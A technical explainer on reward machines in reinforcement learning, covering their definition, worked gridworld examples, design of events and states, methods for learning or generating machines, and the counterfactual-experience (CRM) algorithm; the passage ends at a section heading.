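# Reward machines in reinforcement learning: counterfactual experience and learned subtasks

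## Reward machines and the learning problem they define

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the reward function of a reinforcement-learning agent. As the agent acts in its environment, the machine takes in a list of detected events (such as the agent picking up coffee or reaching the office), moves between a small number of internal states, and outputs the agent's reward. Its state records the agent's progress through the task. Four researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, introduced reward machines in 2018. Programmers can use them to reward behaviour that spans many steps, and the learning algorithm has access to the stages of the task, which an ordinary reward function hides.

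### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard model of its situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $0 < \gamma \le 1$. At each step the agent observes the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward do not depend on earlier history.

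A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single reward of 1 adds about 0.39 to the return if it arrives on the tenth step and about 0.14 if it arrives on the twentieth. The agent therefore gets a higher return by earning the same reward sooner.

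The Q-function $q(s,a)$ gives the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent that had the Q-function of an optimal policy could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning estimates this function from experience. In its tabular form it keeps one number $\tilde q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the number for the pair just tried:

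$$\tilde q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - \tilde q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, or the reward alone if $s'$ ends the episode. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference each update closes. The agent commonly explores with an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Under standard conditions on the learning rate, the estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

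This update does not depend on why the agent took action $a$, and the maximum uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method: it can learn about one policy from experience gathered under a different policy. For example, an agent that moves at random can learn the shortest route home. Both of the Toronto group's main methods for exploiting reward machines depend on this property because they train policies that the agent is not following at the time.

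A table does not work when the states are continuous or too numerous to visit, so deep Q-networks (DQN) use a neural network instead. They store past experiences $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer and train the network on random samples from it, which reduces the correlation between successive updates. Old experience stays usable because the learning is off-policy. The convergence guarantee no longer holds with a neural network.

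### The case for opening the reward function

In the update above, the reward is just a number. The agent can find out the reward for a step by taking it, but has no access to the rule that determines the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) questioned this convention in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They accept that an agent should not know in advance how the world will respond to its actions, but reward is different because no sensor picks it up from the environment. Even for a robot in the real world, "someone must program" it. That program usually contains the programmer's idea of the task, including its stages, conditions and prohibitions, but the learner has no access to any of this in the standard set-up.

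The argument is a good one for rewards that somebody has written as code, where it is hard to see what the learner gains from not having access to it. It is less useful where the reward comes from people's judgements. Someone who picks the better of two pieces of behaviour may have a clear standard in mind, but there is no code to show the agent. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, count demonstrations, feedback and preferences of this kind as alternatives to a hand-written reward, and point out that these do not specify the task itself. Access to the code also doesn't tell the agent how the environment behaves, so an agent given the rule "coffee first, then the office" still has to find out where the coffee is.

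### What a reward machine consists of

A learning algorithm can do little with a reward function written as arbitrary code, so a reward machine expresses the function in a form whose parts the algorithm can use. Its designer starts with a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of named events that matter to the task. After every environment step, an event detector called the labelling function, $L(s,a,s')$, returns the subset of these events that are now true. Changes of machine state depend only on this subset, so the machine doesn't need the raw details of the environment.

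In the definition that Toro Icarte and colleagues settled on, a reward machine is a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one in which every episode starts.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$, that end the task. It is empty for a task that never ends.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of true events and returns the next machine state.
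- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ is the reward function of the machine. It assigns to each machine state a whole reward function over environment steps.

A reward machine switches the agent from one reward function to another as the task advances, so the agent can be rewarded differently while fetching coffee and while delivering it. Many tasks need only a simple reward machine, in which $\delta_r$ returns a number that depends on the machine state and the events just detected, $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$. This version suits tasks with fixed rewards for events. The full version is necessary when the reward depends on information the events leave out, as when a robot receives a small penalty for the force it applies to its joints. Given a labelling function, any simple machine can be rewritten as a full one that gives the same rewards.

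A reward machine can make the reward depend on any feature of the history that a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can capture. It therefore cannot express rewards that depend on a count with no upper limit.

### The coffee task, step by step

The running example in this literature is a small office drawn as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Some squares hold a coffee station, one holds the mail, one is the office where deliveries go, and several hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Four more squares, labeled A to D, are used for patrol tasks. Each event is true when the agent stands on a matching square.

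The coffee task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. The simple reward machine for it needs two machine states besides the terminal ones.

| Machine state | Events true after the step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
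| $u_1$ (has coffee) | neither office nor decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office | terminal | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

Suppose the agent starts on an empty square with the machine in $u_0$. As the agent walks along a corridor, the labelling function returns the empty set at each step, so the machine stays in $u_0$ and the reward is 0. The agent then crosses the office square. The labelling function returns {office}, but $u_0$ has no transition that depends on the office, so the machine stays in $u_0$ and the reward is 0. When the agent reaches a coffee station, the label is {coffee} and the machine moves to $u_1$, still with a reward of 0. The agent then walks back to the office. The label is {office} again, but because the machine is now in $u_1$, it moves to a terminal state and outputs 1. If the agent had stepped on a decoration at any point, the episode would have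 ended there with no reward.

If the agent entered the office from the same neighbouring square on both visits, then $s$, $a$ and $s'$ were identical, but the first visit gave a reward of 0 and the second gave 1. No function $r(s,a,s')$ can return both values. The reward is non-Markovian relative to the environment alone, because it depends on whether the agent has been to a coffee station since the episode began. Q-learning on grid squares would mix the two outcomes into one estimate. On a square between the coffee and the office, the agent should move towards the coffee before collecting it and towards the office afterwards, but a policy that takes only the square as input cannot distinguish the two cases.

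### The cross-product and the method to beat

The remedy is to treat the pair $\langle s,u\rangle$, the environment state together with the machine state, as the state in which the agent acts. The set of all such pairs is the cross-product. Its transition probabilities follow directly from the two parts:

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

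The environment is the only source of randomness in the transitions. Once the agent has moved from $s$ to $s'$, the next machine state is fixed. The step's reward, $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$, depends on the current pair, the action and the next environment state, so the Markov assumption holds again. A terminal machine state does not change and gives no further reward. In the coffee task, stepping onto the office square in $u_0$ and doing so in $u_1$ are now different transitions with different rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged MDP as in the original environment with the machine attached, so solving one also solves the other.

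The office grid has more than one coffee station, and the one closest to the agent's start is not on the quickest route for the whole errand. The value of a pair $\langle s,u_0\rangle$ includes the discounted reward for the eventual delivery, so the optimal policy takes a longer walk to the coffee in return for a shorter walk afterwards.

The obvious way to learn such a policy is to run an ordinary algorithm on the pairs and make no further use of the machine. This is the cross-product baseline. Its tabular form stores a number $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ for every combination of environment state, machine state and action. At each step the agent chooses an action from the current pair and takes it. The algorithm then applies the labelling function, looks up the reward $r$ and the next machine state $u'$, and updates one entry:

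$$\tilde q(s,u,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,u,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',u',a') - \tilde q(s,u,a)\,\bigr]$$

Learning this way can be slow. If every entry starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, nothing changes until the agent happens to complete a delivery. The final step then raises one entry, for the last square before the office with the machine in $u_1$, from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent takes the same route with coffee, the entry one step earlier rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The effect of the reward spreads back one step at a time from the office to the coffee station, and only then reaches the entries for $u_0$ that govern the search for coffee.

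The baseline also wastes much of the agent's experience. When the agent walks to the office without coffee, the baseline updates only the entries for $u_0$, where the walk counts as a poor way of getting coffee. The same walk with coffee would have finished the task. The reward machine contains all the information needed to work this out, but the baseline doesn't use it.

The baseline is still a fair comparison, and a stronger one than it may look. It has the same reward and the same memory of the task as the methods compared with it, so any advantage they show must come from using the machine's structure. It also works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and inherits that algorithm's guarantees. With tabular Q-learning it converges to an optimal policy, so no other method can end up with a better one. In the tabular case, another method can still be more sample efficient, meaning that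 it reaches an optimal policy in fewer environment steps.

### Where the idea came from

The difficulty with the two office visits is much older than reward machines. In *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, Singh (1992) built composite tasks from sequences of elementary ones, such as visiting several marked squares of a grid in a fixed order. He noted that the reward in such a task depends on the current sub-task as well as on the state, so he added one memory bit per elementary task to the model to record its completion. This is an early form of the cross-product. Singh did not give his learner the sequence of sub-goals. Separate Q-learning modules competed to specialise in the elementary tasks, while a gating module learned which of them to use at each point.

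Singh also proved that, under certain conditions, the Q-values of an elementary task inside a composite one differ from its stand-alone Q-values only by a constant, so a solved sub-task can be reused with almost no extra learning. One of his conditions is that each elementary task has a single final state. The coffee task violates it, because the agent can finish "get coffee" at more than one station and the choice affects the walk that follows. Learning each leg separately and joining the results, which is safe in Singh's setting, can therefore give a suboptimal route in the office.

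In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied history-dependent rewards in planning, where the model of the environment is known. They too used the example of coffee, with the agent earning a reward for delivering it only if somebody had asked for it. They wrote such rewards as formulas in a temporal logic, with operators for "once in the past" and "since", and gave an algorithm that produces an ordinary MDP by attaching to each state a formula recording the relevant part of the history. Designers could already add suitable memory variables by hand, but they remarked that doing it well took "considerable cleverness".

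Reinforcement learning used finite-state machines to restrict what an agent may do before it used them to define rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, by Parr and Russell, took this approach in the late 1990s. Its hierarchical abstract machines are partial programs for behaviour, with choice points that learning fills in. On a navigation problem with about 3,600 states, Q-learning under such a program needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that plain Q-learning reached after 9 million. As with reward machines, the learning runs over pairs of machine state and environment state. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their Q-learning baseline amounts to turning the reward machine into a hierarchical abstract machine and solving it with Parr and Russell's algorithm.

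In Parr and Russell's scheme, the environment supplies the reward and the machine restricts which policies the agent can follow. Learning therefore converges to the best policy within those restrictions, which may be worse than the best one available. A reward machine defines the reward without restricting the agent's actions, so using its structure need not exclude any optimal policy.

The immediate predecessor of reward machines came from the same Toronto group. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) wrote tasks as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about what happens over time, and gave a reward of 1 when the formula came true. Their algorithm, LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), simplifies the formula as events occur. "Eventually b, and then eventually c" becomes "eventually c" once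 b has happened. The algorithm treats each remaining formula as a sub-task. If one task is to reach b and then c, and another is to reach d and then c, they share the sub-task "eventually c", so the algorithm learns three Q-functions in all. It updates all three after every step, whichever task the agent is attempting. The limitation is that the reward depends only on whether the agent has completed the task, whereas a reward machine can give different rewards for different behaviour.

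Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the reward machine in 2018 together with Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which applied the simultaneous updates previously used for formulas to machine states, with a separate Q-function for each state. They added two methods in a longer article, which circulated from 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2022. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) relabels each real step once for every machine state, and hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) learns a separate sub-policy for each transition of the machine.

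The definition of a reward machine changed after 2018. In the 2018 version, the machine attached reward functions to transitions between machine states, the labelling function took only the environment state as input, and there were no terminal states. The machine for the coffee task therefore had four states, including two that only held the agent after success or failure. The later version attaches reward functions to the machine states themselves, lets the labelling function use the whole step $(s,a,s')$, and adds terminal states. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that moving the reward functions from transitions to states loses no expressive power and leaves the designer fewer of them to write.

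## Writing a machine and its event detectors

A learner can exploit only the structure the designer writes into the machine, so the benefit depends on the designer's choice of events, states, transitions and rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine with a single state can express any reward function that depends only on the current step. Such a machine is valid, but it has no stages for a learning algorithm to use.

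The example here is "make a bridge", a task from a Minecraft-like gridworld. Andreas, Klein and Levine built the gridworld for their 2017 work on policy sketches, and the Toronto group later adopted it for reward machines. The agent must collect iron and wood, then go to a factory.

### Choosing the events

Three events are enough for the bridge task: iron, wood and factory. Each is true when the agent stands on a matching square. In a gridworld, a detector looks up the agent's coordinates. For a robot with a camera, detecting each event is a separate perception problem, so the detectors usually take more work to build than the reward machine.

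In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a language model design reward machines, and the rules in its instructions would work just as well for a human designer. An event should be the completion of an action that the task names, or a condition that the agent has to reach or avoid. Events should distinguish between objects only where the task does. No event should count anything, because the machine already tracks progress. A "has both materials" event would break this last rule. It would shorten the bridge machine to two states, but the learner would lose the stage at which the agent holds one material and still needs the other.

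Designers must also decide whether an event is momentary or lasting. Standing on the iron square is momentary. An open drawer stays open until something closes it, so a machine for "open the drawer" needs a backward transition for when the drawer shuts again. Parac and Ardon attach a reward of −1 to any transition that leaves the completed state. Without this penalty, an agent could repeatedly open and close the drawer and collect the reward each time. Leaving events out of the machine creates other loopholes, which a later section covers.

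### Choosing the states and transitions

Two histories need different machine states if the same continuation would earn different rewards after each. An agent that collects wood and then visits the factory earns the reward if it already had iron, but not if it had only wood, so "has iron" and "has wood" must be separate states. The order in which the agent collected the two materials doesn't affect the reward for any continuation, so a single state, "has both", covers both orders.

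A designer who fixes the order as iron, wood, factory gets this machine:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (nothing) | iron | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (iron) | wood | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ (iron and wood) | factory | terminal | 1 |

The machine that accepts the materials in either order is slightly larger:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
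|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (nothing) | iron | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | wood | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (iron) | wood | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ (wood) | iron | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ (iron and wood) | factory | terminal | 1 |

In both machines, any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. Not counting the terminal state and the self-loops, the fixed-order machine needs three states and three edges, and the free-order machine needs four states and five edges. If iron and wood could be true on the same step, the free-order machine would also need an edge from $u_0$ straight to $u_3$, and the two existing edges out of $u_0$ would have to be labeled "iron and not wood" and "wood and not iron" so that only one transition applies at a time.

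A policy sketch, like the fixed-order machine, lists named sub-tasks in a set sequence. Such a list is easy to write, but it can add a requirement that isn't part of the task. For example, an agent might start at one end of a corridor with wood 4 steps away, iron 10 steps away and the factory 12 steps away. Under the free order, it picks up both materials on the way and finishes in 12 steps. Under the fixed order, it must get the iron first, so it walks 10 steps to the iron, 6 back to the wood and 8 to the factory, for a total of 24. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return falls from about 0.31 to about 0.09. No learning algorithm can fix this, because the longer walk is optimal for the reward the designer wrote. The fixed order also makes early exploration harder, since an agent that happens to find wood first has made no progress.

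Allowing either order also adds a fourth machine state. On a grid of 400 squares with four actions, each machine state needs 1,600 entries in the cross-product baseline's table, so the fourth raises the total from 4,800 to 6,400. The baseline also has to learn the walk to the factory's materials separately for an agent with iron and an agent with wood. Relabelling each step for every machine state reduces the extra interaction this requires, but the fourth state then means one more update per step.

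For the bridge, allowing either order is clearly worth an extra state, but the trade-off gets worse as the number of items grows. With $n$ items in a fixed order and a final visit to the factory, the machine has $n+1$ states. If the agent may collect the items in any order, it has $2^n$ states, one for each subset already collected, and $n2^{n-1}+1$ edges. For five items, the fixed order needs 6 states, while the free order needs 32 states and 81 edges.

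Many tasks fall between these extremes. In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, the agent must visit two red objects, then two blue ones, then two green ones, in either order within each color. If visits out of turn have no effect, the machine needs 9 states besides the terminal one. It would need 6 if the the order were fully fixed and 63 if the objects could be visited in any order. A designer should therefore encode the order constraints that the task has and no others.

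Extra states can help even when the reward doesn't require them. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that can see only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the red room or the blue room, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. A one-state machine defines this reward correctly, but an agent in the hallway can't tell from it whether it has pressed the button or already searched one of the rooms. A three-state machine supports an optimal policy of pressing the button, trying the blue room, and then trying the red one. A fourth state lets the machine represent everything relevant the agent has learned about the cookie's location.

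### Choosing the terminal states and rewards

A terminal state can mark failure as well as success. In one of Parac and Ardon's environments, objects disappear when the agent picks them up. If the task requires a strict order, picking up the wrong object makes success impossible, so their machines end the episode there. The bridge machine needs no failure state, because visiting the factory early does no harm. A machine for a patrol task, which never ends, can give a reward of 1 for each completed round.

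Rewarding the agent only at the end keeps the reward simple but gives the agent little to learn from at first. Designers often add rewards for intermediate stages, but the agent can then settle at one of those stages instead of finishing the task. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, had this problem with cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a hinged pole. The task was to visit a region on the left and then stay in a region on the right. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the agent had visited the left region, and 10 per step in the right region. Going right was clearly the better policy, yet in some training runs the agent stayed on the left and ended with a total reward of about 800 per episode.

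A second machine was then added to end the episode if the cart stayed in the left half for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with it reached about 3,000. This condition can't be met before step 400 of a 500-step episode, so an agent that stays on the left loses only the last 100 steps of a modest reward. It is surprising that such a small loss was enough, and ten runs are few, but the result shows that a terminal state can guide training as well as define the task.

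The penalty on a robot's joints, mentioned earlier, is a reward that events can't capture. If it grows with the forces $a$ that the robot applies, the full reward machine pays:

$$\delta_r(u)(s,a,s') = \rho_u\bigl(L(s,a,s')\bigr) - c\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho_u$ is the reward for events in machine state $u$, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With $c = 0.1$ and two joints, the penalty is 0.2 for forces of 1 and 1, and 0.002 for forces of 0.1 and 0.1. Both steps may produce the same events, and adding a "high force" event would only distinguish forces above one threshold from those below it. The full machine can also apply a larger penalty in a state where the robot is carrying something fragile.

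### Translating temporal logic

A designer can write a task as a formula and have a program build the reward machine, which can be easier than drawing the machine by hand. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, Camacho and colleagues (2019) argued that reward functions written in many formal languages can be translated automatically into reward machines, and Middleton and colleagues (2020) partly implemented this translation.

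With $\Diamond$ for "eventually", the bridge task reads:

$$\Diamond(\text{iron} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory}) \;\wedge\; \Diamond(\text{wood} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{factory})$$

Each half of the formula becomes a small automaton with three states: waiting for the material, waiting for the factory, and done. The translator runs the two side by side and gives a reward of 1 when both are done. This is correct because both halves are complete on the first factory visit after the agent has the second material. But the combination has nine states, while the machine in the table above has five, including its terminal state. The extra states distinguish, for instance, an agent that has iron from one that has iron and has also made a useless trip to the factory. A standard minimisation step merges these duplicates. If the translator omits it, the learner does extra work on redundant states.

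Gómez Ruiz and colleagues object that translation typically produces large automata in which people can no longer recognise the task. They keep the machine small and use signal temporal logic inside the event detectors. This logic can express conditions on real-valued measurements over time, such as "the car in front has been too close for ten steps". A machine with only the event "too close" would need a chain of about ten states to count the steps, but it needs no extra states if the whole condition is a single event.

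The learner can no longer access the memory. Two moments with the same observation and machine state may now differ in how long the car has been too close, so the pair no longer contains everything that determines the next reward. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short time windows for this reason. They also let the agent observe a number that measures how far the formula is from becoming true or false, which restores part of the missing information.

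The test task was to find a key and open a door in square grids of side 6 to 12, with five training runs per grid and method. On the largest grid, agents with a machine averaged a reward of 0.98, against 0.20 for the same algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, PPO) without one. On most grids, the average without a machine was close to 0.20, 0.39 or 0.78, which is what one, two or four successful runs out of five would give. These averages didn't fall steadily with size, since plain PPO did worst on the smallest grid (0.18). The machine made training more reliable, but the experiment can't show how much temporal logic contributed, because the baseline had no machine and "has the key" would have worked as an ordinary event.

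### Learning a machine from experience

If nobody can write the machine, a program can search for one that fits recorded behaviour. These search methods differ mainly in what they must be given in advance.

In their 2019 work on the cookie rooms, Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that the event detectors already existed. The agent first explores at random and records the labels. For every step $t$ of every recorded run $i$, the program takes the set $N$ of labels that have ever followed the current machine state and label, and it searches for a machine that minimises

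$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log |N_{x_{i,t},\,L(e_{i,t})}|$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the machine state and $L(e_{i,t})$ is the label at that step. The sum is small when the machine state narrows down what can happen next. After the agent has found the red room empty, for example, the blue room is certain to contain the cookie, so a machine with a state for this has a smaller set at that point than a one-state machine. Matching the reward would not have been enough, because the useless one-state machine also does that. The search begins with a random machine and changes one transition at a time. In three gridworlds with limited vision, agents that learned a machine in this way outperformed several deep-learning methods that relied on recurrent neural networks for memory.

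Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replaced the separate detectors with a formula over the raw observation on each transition, such as $5 \le x < 6$ and $5 \le y < 6$ for a particular office. Somebody still has to write these formulas. When the designer supplies the machine, their algorithm QSRM learns exactly as QRM does and gives identical results with the same random seeds. Krug and Neider expected this, since naming each formula turns the symbolic machine back into an ordinary one.

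More importantly, a program can now learn the detectors together with the machine. Krug and Neider's second algorithm, LSRM, starts from a machine with one state and trains a policy on it. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the machine did not predict, LSRM stores the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine that agrees with all the counterexamples, and training restarts. In the less demanding version, the user supplies only a template, "each coordinate lies in some interval", and the solver fills in the bounds.

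They tried this on two errands in an office of 15 by 11 squares, in a continuous version of the same office, and on a modified Mountain Car problem in which a car must climb one hill, come almost to rest in the valley, and then climb the other hill. LSRM reached the best possible score in the discrete office and a good but not optimal one in the continuous environments. In the continuous office, the box it learned for the first destination was off by at most about 0.002 of a square on any side. Ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network that received the last 100 observations both did worse. However, these observations consist of a few coordinates, and an interval for each coordinate describes a place naturally, whereas intervals on the pixel values of camera images would describe an open drawer poorly.

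LSRM still needs the environment to provide rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also drops that requirement and infers the machine from an expert's behaviour. If the expert is in the same place twice and chooses its actions differently, the two histories must have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a solver looks for event labels and transitions that satisfy all the constraints. Finding the rewards is a separate step that earlier work covers.

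They proved that histories up to length $|S|u_{\max}^2$ are always sufficient, where $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a 4 by 4 grid and a patrol with four machine states, this bound is 256 steps. In practice, a length of 9 was enough to recover the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells, apart from their names. Even at that length, the histories produced about 414 million constraint pairs, taking up almost 25 gigabytes.

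An active version of the method picks pairs on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagree, so that one answer can eliminate many candidates. It reached length 13 using 292,000 pairs and 0.15 gigabytes, and took about an hour instead of two. In the better of its two settings, 96.6% of 30 trials ended with the correct machine, while randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates. These results assume that the program can look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. Shehab and colleagues describe the result as a foundation rather than a finished practical method, which seems right given that the grid has only 16 cells.

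### Generating a machine with language and vision models

Language models can help turn a plain-English description into a reward machine. Parac and Ardon describe an earlier system that does this, ARM-FM (Castanyer et al., 2025). It uses foundation models to produce the reward machine and implements the event detectors as code based on the environment's source code. This works in a simulator, but not for a robot in a real kitchen, which has no source code.

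RM-VLM replaces that code with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. A language model proposes events for a whole set of tasks and then writes the machines. The vision model labels images from recorded episodes with the events that are true in each. A smaller network trained on these labels does the labelling while the agent acts. Because the labels contain errors, the agent receives a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. Parac and Ardon used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as both the language model and the vision model.

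The generated machines were compared with expert-written machines on twelve tasks, four in each of three environments: a small grid (GeoGrid), a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window and a cube (OGBench-Scene), and a 3D room with boxes and balls (MiniWorld-Pickup). Each entry below gives the number of correct machines in 40 attempts.

| Instructions to the model | GeoGrid | OGBench-Scene | MiniWorld-Pickup |
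|---|---|---|---|
| A machine for each independent sub-goal, using the experts' events | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A single machine for the whole task, using the experts' events | 40 | 10 | 37 |
| A machine for each independent sub-goal, using the model's own events | 40 | 38 | 36 |

All 30 failures in the robot environment come from three tasks, and the model failed all ten attempts at each. These tasks let the agent complete sub-goals, such as opening the drawer and opening the window, in several orders. Free order alone doesn't explain the failures, because the model made no mistakes on the GeoGrid task with six objects, which also allows several orders. The robot tasks are further complicated because drawers and windows can close again. If the drawer and the window can each be locked, unlocked or open, a single machine needs nine states, with backward transitions throughout. Two machines with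 three states each are much easier to write, and a program can combine them afterwards. Writing separate machines is probably better for people too.

Agents trained with RM-VLM succeeded in 95 to 100% of test episodes on the GeoGrid tasks, 53 to 98% on the robot tasks and 56 to 93% in the 3D room. On every task they did better than imitation of the recorded behaviour and better than two methods in which the vision model judged the task as a whole. The closest result was 98% against 73%, for opening the drawer and the window. But Parac and Ardon trained these agents on events and machines written by experts, not on the generated ones. The comparison therefore supports using a machine together with a vision model, but RM-VLM had human knowledge about the tasks that the other methods lacked. Nobody has yet shown in these environments that an agent can go from an English sentence to a trained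 policy without an expert's machine.

The detectors are the weaker part of the system. The vision model labelled 99.6% of cases correctly in GeoGrid and 99.3% for "the cube is in the drawer", but only 74.6% for "the drawer is open" and 59.0% for "the window is open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of the frames, so a detector that always output "no" would have been right more often. A later section covers how such errors affect the agent.

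RM-VLM also needs human input beyond the plain English it starts from. Parac and Ardon wrote a description of each scene and a list of its physical rules, for example that a locked drawer can't open, and they used some correctly labelled episodes to measure how often the vision model was wrong. Labelling the events took between 30 and 125 GPU-hours per environment. That much computation is reasonable when many tasks share the same recordings, but for a single task as small as the bridge, writing five transitions by hand is easier.

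## Generating experience for every machine state

Once a designer has written a reward machine, a program can compute the machine's next state and reward for any current state and any events, without another step in the environment. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses this to recover information that the cross-product baseline discards. When an agent without coffee walks into the office, CRM also computes the reward an agent with coffee would have received for the same move, and trains the policy for that situation too.

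### Relabelling a single step

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in environment state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. CRM applies the labelling function once to find out which events are true. For every machine state $\bar u$, it then looks up the reward and the next machine state that would have followed if the machine had been in $\bar u$. With $\sigma$ for the set of true events, this gives one experience per machine state:

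$$\bigl\{\,\bigl(\langle s,\bar u\rangle,\ a,\ \bar r,\ \langle s',\bar u'\rangle\bigr) : \bar u \in U\,\bigr\}, \qquad \bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u,\sigma), \quad \bar r = \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s')$$

One experience in this set is the real one, in which $\bar u$ is the machine's actual state. The others have the same $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and can differ only in their machine states and reward. The reward machine determines these exactly, so CRM does not have to predict how the environment will respond to an action.

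CRM works for full reward machines as well as simple ones, because each machine state's reward function takes the whole step as input. If a robot's reward machine penalizes force more while the robot carries something fragile, CRM can compute that penalty from the forces the robot applied, even if its gripper was empty.

With the free-order bridge machine from the previous section, every step produces four experiences. The table shows them for a step onto the wood square and a step onto the factory square.

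| Assumed machine state | Next state and reward after wood | Next state and reward after factory |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (nothing) | $u_2$, 0 | $u_0$, 0 |
| $u_1$ (iron) | $u_3$, 0 | $u_1$, 0 |
| $u_2$ (wood) | $u_2$, 0 | $u_2$, 0 |
| $u_3$ (iron and wood) | $u_3$, 0 | terminal, 1 |

An agent that enters the factory with no materials gets no reward, but in the counterfactual experience generated for $u_3$, the same step completes the bridge. Similarly, a step onto wood moves the machine to "has wood" if the agent had nothing, and to "has both" if it already had iron.

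### The tabular algorithm

The algorithm uses the same table $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ as the baseline and runs as follows:

1. Give every $\tilde q(s,u,a)$ a starting value.
2. At the start of an episode, observe $s$ and set $u$ to $u_0$.
3. Choose an action $a$ from the pair $\langle s,u\rangle$, for example with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule. Take it and observe $s'$.
4. Compute the label $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$.
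5. For every $\bar u \in U$, compute $\bar r = \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s')$ and $\bar u' = \delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)$, then update
$$\tilde q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',\bar u',a') - \tilde q(s,\bar u,a)\,\bigr]$$
Leave out the term with $\gamma$ if $s'$ is terminal or $\bar u'$ is in $F$.
6. Replace $u$ with $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ and $s$ with $s'$. End the episode if either is terminal, and otherwise return to step 3.

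The baseline differs only in step 5, which it performs once, for the actual machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that adding CRM to tabular Q-learning takes two lines of code. The agent still acts on its actual machine state, and only that state carries over to the next step. The updates for other machine states affect its behaviour later, when the machine reaches those states.

The test for a terminal state in step 5 applies to each $\bar u$ separately. When the agent enters the factory, the task ends for $u_3$ and continues for the other three machine states. If the agent actually has both materials, the episode ends there, but the experiences for $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ still include the value of continuing from the factory square.

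### Learning the way to the office without coffee

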